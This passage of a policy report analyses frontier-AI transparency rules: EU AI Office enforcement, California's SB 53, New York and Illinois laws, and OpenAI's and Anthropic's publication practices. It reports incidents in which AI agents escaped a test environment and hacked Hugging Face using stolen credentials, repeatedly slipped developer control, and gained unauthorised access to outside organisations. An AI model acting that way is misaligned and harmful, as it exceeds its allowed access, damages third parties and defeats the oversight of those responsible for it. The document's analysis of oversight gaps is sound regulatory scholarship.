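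The Code also has open words, and the Commission has begun to publish interpretations of them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, interprets the commitment to assign clear responsibility for risks and give those in charge "appropriate" resources. It draws on proportionality and on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist.

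### Signatories, refusals and open-source models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the one on transparency, as Blankvoort and colleagues note. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

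A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show by other means that it does. It must also use the template for training data, which is part of the law and separate from the Code. Signatories' public training-data summaries differ little from those of other companies. The AI Accountability Lab gave Meta's Muse Spark the same grades as most of Anthropic's models, a C and a D+, and gave xAI's Grok 4.5 two Cs. Signing matters more for model reports, because a provider that hasn't signed has not promised to send the AI Office a report in the Code's form at release, or to publish a summary when one is necessary.

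Open-source models get a partial exemption. A provider that releases a model under a free licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on how to use it does not have to prepare the documentation for authorities and downstream companies. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary, and it loses the exemption if the model has systemic risk. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect an open model, though its weights reveal little about the training data. Open projects have produced some of the best summaries, including those for Apertus and OpenLLM France's Luciole. They may find disclosure easier because they have fewer commercial secrets and smaller datasets to describe.

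### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. It could not investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can then require changes. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said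 on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum is therefore 15 million euros for companies with turnover below 500 million euros, and 600 million for a company with turnover of 20 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, so a provider cannot safely stay silent and wait for officials to prove a breach.

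The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that each request was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggested. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

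According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests to the news outlet. The Commission did not send these questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions, how they comply with copyright rules.

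These requests begin to give "adequate" a meaning in practice. A provider asked about outside evaluators' access can infer that the AI Office considers such access part of managing risk. But the Commission did not publish a threshold for how much access is enough, although it had published one for scraped domains.

In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about specific incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office made the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered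 how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked for information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

So far the requests have not led to a public finding or a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

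The companies may have a legal defence because the AI Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, a developer could withhold information about a dangerous model from the AI Office for as long as it used the model only for research, even if the model had already harmed outsiders.

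### Providers' declarations and confidential reports

An open letter to EU leaders in November objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories included the advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. A developer that under-reports computing power could avoid the presumption of systemic risk, and with it the duties in Article 55.

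The case for the present system is that companies will tell a regulator more if it keeps the answers confidential. A public report on the pathogen test would have to leave out the dangerous transcripts, and a company's lawyers would probably also remove candid remarks about weak safeguards. The AI Office can receive both, and it can compare reports that rival companies would not show each other.

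This argument is convincing for information that is dangerous to publish. What happened in October also gives it some support, because the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and could demand more. But the Commission has not said whether the replies were any fuller, and outsiders cannot check. By contrast, university researchers could check the training-data summaries by counting the missing documents and identifying the empty fields. Confidentiality is harder to justify for the summaries, because website owners need the information themselves to exercise their rights.

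A long confidential report can still be unreliable, because the provider chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. The AI Office's best check is its power to test models itself, which requires staff and expertise. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee could use these channels to report that a company had left out a bad result.

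Better access might still miss some important decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. A developer could plan ten pathogen tests, stop after three reassuring ones and report those three accurately. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would require providers to disclose their choices while leaving them free to make them.

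## How US state laws hold developers to rules they write themselves

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. The states require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, rather than supplying a form or a code as the European Commission did.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers how companies manage severe risks, while training data falls under a separate California law, AB 2013.

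### Who has to comply with SB 53

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

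A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained such a model would have to publish a short report on it but would not need a safety framework. If it failed to publish the report, it would not face SB 53's civil penalty, which applies only to large developers.

Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer with a more efficient training method could stay below the threshold and still build a model that helps novices make pathogens. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers, which is difficult when developers measure their own computing power.

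### The framework and the report on each new model

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

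The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. Four concern decisions about a model: the thresholds at which its capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards for those dangers, how the developer reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively itself, and how it uses outside evaluators. Four concern the company itself: how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, responds to serious incidents, makes sure staff follow the framework, and manages the risks of using its own models. The last two are how the developer takes account of existing standards and when it updates the framework.

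The developer must then comply with what it has written. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity, but now it also breaks the law. A company can still loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The wording seems to let a company drop a safeguard and release a model weeks before it explains the change.

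The other public document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give seven facts: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A model card or system card that contains this information is enough.

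Under SB 53, the developer whose model helped novices make a pathogen would have to publish a summary of the test and its result, assuming it ran the test under its framework. The EU's Code doesn't guarantee that much. But SB 53 sets no minimum length for the summary, so it might be enough for the developer to write that the model gave novices some help, but less than a threshold the developer chose itself.

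### What goes to the state in confidence

Developers don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule". The Office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

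All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

California's public records law does not apply to either kind of report. From January 2027, the Office will produce a yearly anonymised and aggregated report for the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. If only two companies report incidents in a year, the Office may have to leave out nearly all the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

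Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks when they report, with reasonable cause, to the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, and monthly updates on what it has done about a complaint.

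### Redactions and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose the developer removed a paragraph on how its testers got the model to give pathogen instructions. It could write that, to protect public safety, it had removed a description of an attack method. Readers would then know roughly what was missing, but not whether the paragraph also contained an embarrassing remark about weak safeguards. Nobody has to approve the redaction, and the developer does not have to send the state an unredacted copy. The five-year rule is mainly useful in a later investigation, when the attorney general could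 demand the full text and check whether the redaction was necessary.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fail to comply with their own framework. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU could fine a company that size up to 600 million euros.

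SB 53 fixes the topics, deadlines and places of publication and leaves most of the substance to the developer:

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Ten topics, publication, a yearly review | Thresholds, safeguards, level of detail |
| Changes to the framework | Publication and a justification within 30 days | Whether to loosen or tighten it |
| Report on a new model | Seven basic facts and four summaries, by the release date | Which tests to run, how much to say about them |
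| Outside evaluators | Disclosure of how far they were involved | Whether to use any |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | The schedule, if reasonable |
| Redactions | Permitted grounds, an explanation, five years' retention | What to remove, unless the attorney general challenges it |

### How New York and Illinois differ

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have let the state's attorney general read each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version required independent audits. Both provisions were dropped during negotiations, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of talks with heavy industry influence.

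Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this by aligning the law with California's, which made the list of topics more specific but left the content to developers.

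Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Both states copied much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the ten topics and the rules on redaction. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

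The main differences are visible in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
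| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Changing the schedule for internal-use reports | Developer specifies | State office must agree | State agency must agree |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
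| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical. But New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, and it could interpret the words "in detail" to require, for example, that a framework name the tests behind each threshold. SB 53 expressly lets California's Office of Emergency Services decide which federal reporting rules count as equivalent to the state's, but does not expressly let it decide how detailed a framework must be.

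A developer that had to write a more detailed framework for New York would have little reason to publish a vaguer one for California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) already describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, which they will remain unless federal law displaces them. More states may join. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

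Illinois's audits are the biggest departure from California's design. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the rules on frameworks and reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, although the developer may restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state, so the auditor may see material that state officials do not.

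The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that auditors in Illinois will check whether AI companies meet their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but accountants check a company's books against rules that apply to other companies too.

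Even so, such audits could settle some arguments that outsiders cannot. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite fierce lobbying by the technology industry, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early accusation under SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, so in the group's view it had broken its own rules and therefore SB 53.

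OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had both high cybersecurity capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. It said it had complied with the law and would clarify the text.

The dispute does not appear to have led to a public ruling or a penalty, so it is still unclear whose reading counts. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and they might treat a safety framework the same way, because the developer could have written it clearly. But a court may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain.

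SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception does not cover a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, which the Act lists as a separate violation. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not obviously be a defence to that violation.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and makes them binding, and because OpenAI's framework contained a fairly specific promise. If OpenAI had written that it would apply "such safeguards as it considers appropriate", the Midas Project would have had almost nothing to accuse it of breaking. SB 53 thus gives company lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer. New York's "in detail" requirement discourages vagueness, if the state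 enforces it.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started an investigation after the attack. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

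In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out.

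Bonta says these assurances were untrue. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

The complaint's caption cites two older California laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers many kinds of misleading business statements. Public nuisance law covers activities that harm a whole community, and Bonta applies it to the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

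SB 53 fits this case badly. The agents ran on experimental models, and a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to others. The break-in may not even have been a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report. Three of the four definitions require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute every part of that definition. If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

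SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Older laws can reach further because they don't depend on what a developer wrote in its framework.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed since the attack. Bonta writes that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

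OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. He pointed to detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would continue to share information with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

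Both accounts of the disclosures could be accurate, because a company can publish long reports on one attack and say little about dozens of smaller incidents. The reports help other labs avoid the same mistake, but they do not let officials judge how often OpenAI loses control or whether the problem is getting worse. Bonta needs the full list of incidents to judge that, and a court can order OpenAI to produce it.

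### Trust, verification and who pays for it

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out an approach it called "trust but verify". The most detailed defence of that approach since then is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It argues that if governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

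Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, as the report discloses. One writer now works at Anthropic, another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is at OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read the report's praise for the companies' role with some care, but its argument about expertise does not depend on who makes it, since OpenAI's engineers do know more about their test environments than any state office.

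The argument is weaker on verification. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers public bodies to check companies' claims, but SB 53 provides few routine ways to do so. The state receives summaries and incident reports from developers. The Act does not require it to test models or inspect the evidence behind the summaries, nor does it expressly give the state the power to do so, as EU law does for the AI Office. An investigation is most likely to start after an employee speaks up or something goes visibly wrong.

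The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this objection soon after the law passed, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It warned that without mandatory outside verification, the state would probably enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The report that inspired the law had also said that "transparency alone is insufficient", and used tobacco companies as its example of an industry that distorted public understanding despite the evidence. The objection seems right to me for the pathogen test, because a false summary could stand for years if nobody outside the company saw the results.

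Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to build such a system. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). California's Government Operations Agency must certify the verification organisations by 1 January 2028.

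Neither law appears to require a developer to hire one of these organisations. Even if certified verifiers were available, a company in California could use none of them, as long as its transparency report was honest about how far outsiders were involved. Illinois's audit requirement may create the demand that California's laws do not, because the same large developers will need auditors from 2028.

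Independent investigations will also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face attack with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for using its models. METR's analysis also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. This does not show that METR's findings were wrong, but few outside groups could afford an investigation of that size without financial help from the company under investigation.

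## How AI companies decide what to publish

State laws and the EU's Code of Practice leave developers to write much of their own safety documentation, so what the public learns depends partly on decisions inside a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail how they make those decisions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is voluntary. Where the law requires more, the company relies on separate documents.

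### Which models get a public report

The Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability, unless an earlier report on safeguards addresses the risk. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and existing models with significant new features. The framework names o1 and o3 as frontier models but does not define the term. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides whether the framework applies.

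OpenAI must test every model the framework covers, but it promises to publish results only "for major deployments", a term it does not define. It could test an internal agent thoroughly and publish nothing about it.

Anthropic publishes system cards with its new models and a separate Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some it uses only internally. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

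SB 53 has taken some of these choices away from companies because it defines a frontier model by computing power. OpenAI's newer framework uses that definition. The company's older framework has no computing threshold, so it can include a small but dangerous model that the law would not cover.

### From a test result to a published page

If the model that helped novices make a pathogen were OpenAI's, it would probably meet the company's "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

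Staff would put the test results in an internal Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group would then decide whether the model had crossed the threshold or needed more tests. If it had crossed, staff would write a second internal report on the safeguards, and the group would recommend whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and can act without its advice. The board can reverse the decision.

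OpenAI would then publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, its reasons for releasing the model and some information about the safeguards. It does not promise to publish either internal report, and the framework does not name anyone who must approve the public version.

Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. They then send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

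The same two people at Anthropic decide whether to accept a risk and approve the public report on it. They know the evidence well, but they have a reason to prefer a report that makes their decision look sound. Anthropic's main check on this is internal. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously flag suspected breaches of the policy.

| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
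|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety" | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but "not limited to" these |
| Explaining a redaction | No promise | Discloses that each redaction exists and will "aim to give a brief justification" |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
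| Who can change the policy | Company leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the trust |

SB 53 has a closed list of reasons for redaction, while both companies leave their own lists open. The law gives a company no ground for removing an embarrassing remark about weak safeguards from a document it requires, but neither company's own policy clearly rules out such a removal.

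Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta promised less about publication in the frameworks they issued in 2025. Google DeepMind focused on telling governments when a model posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. xAI listed information it might publish, and allowed redactions for public safety, national security and intellectual property. Meta relied on model cards and research papers. Each company can rewrite its framework, though SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and explain material changes.

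### Changing the policy

Anthropic made the biggest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, when it released version 3.0. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

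The company argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right to me. Changing a policy may improve it and still give people who trusted the old version less reason to trust the new one.

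Anthropic has changed the policy four more times since February, and not all of the changes loosened it. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

In a smaller case from 2024, also in the log, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may be a good reason, but Anthropic could not have extended a regulator's deadline so easily.

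OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which updates the framework needs. A committee of OpenAI's board and the board of its Irish subsidiary see material changes "for oversight".

### Late and missing cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, later added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3. Critics replied that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's earlier models, and that this was a reason to report on it.

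OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card two days after it released GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2025) noted that the card was the first under the current Preparedness Framework. A card published on time can still contain little information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for its description of how it acquired the training data.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company called the first release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was keeping them.

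xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company for releasing the model without one. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but users could not see the results when they started using it.

Google had a reason to release Gemini early, because experimental access can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss, but this doesn't explain why it couldn't publish the results it already had. OpenAI's argument is more convincing, because a full report on every minor model would take staff away from the most dangerous ones. It would be stronger if OpenAI had first published its definition of a frontier model.

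SB 53 would now make some of these gaps illegal. If a model met the computing threshold, a large developer could not wait six weeks to publish its report. An "experimental" label might still matter, because the law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company could hardly rely on that exception if it had put the model in a consumer app.

A company may also publish a risk report when it judges that a model falls below the threshold in its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which its policy then required the company to make a case that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming difficult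 and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI's current policy is to decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models under EU rules. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This way, OpenAI avoids writing about a model it is about to replace, but customers may keep using the old model for months after the new one arrives.

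### Checking one rating: Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows what it would take to check a company's conclusion about one risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra because the model's preliminary test results were so strong.

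A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either work "without human intervention" to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened" critical systems that are in real use, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It explained that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is a looser test than "without human intervention", since a person could still give occasional hints. The explanation also leaves out the phrase about severity levels.

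A reader who wanted to check the rating against the framework would need evidence for each part of the definition:

| Part of the threshold | Evidence a reader would need |
|---|---|
| Exploits that work | Confirmation from someone who reproduced them |
| "all severity levels" | A count of the flaws by severity |
| "many hardened" systems | The number and type of targets, and how well their owners had secured them |
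| "without human intervention" | A record of every hint, correction and restart |
| The model's tools | The software, time and computing power it had, and how often it failed |

OpenAI couldn't safely publish all of this, because a list of unpatched systems would help attackers. It could publish the counts immediately, let an outside evaluator inspect the details, and publish those details after the systems' owners had fixed the flaws.

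Readers would also need to know what score OpenAI had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The framework calls these scores "indicative thresholds" but does not list them among the things the company publishes. Even readers who knew the score could not reach OpenAI's conclusion by calculation alone, because the company makes the final determination through "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

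The framework's wording had already caused a dispute over the models that broke into Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the attack met the Critical standard because the AI had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Fortune also reported that the framework's vague language, including the phrase about severity levels, left room for disagreement. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review. Its later description of Astra, if applied to those models, would have strengthened the case for calling them Critical.

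The rating matters because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI described these measures on 18 August, two weeks before it concluded that Astra was Critical, so it can argue that it had already specified the safeguards when the rule took effect. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

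The Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same definition as OpenAI's older framework for its highest cyber tier but leaves out the instruction to halt development. OpenAI has designated the newer framework, not the older one, as its framework under SB 53. If California accused OpenAI of breaking the halt rule, the company could reply that the rule was a voluntary promise. The state could respond that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices.

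OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI still used the existing threshold to rate Astra in September.

### Models that stay inside the company

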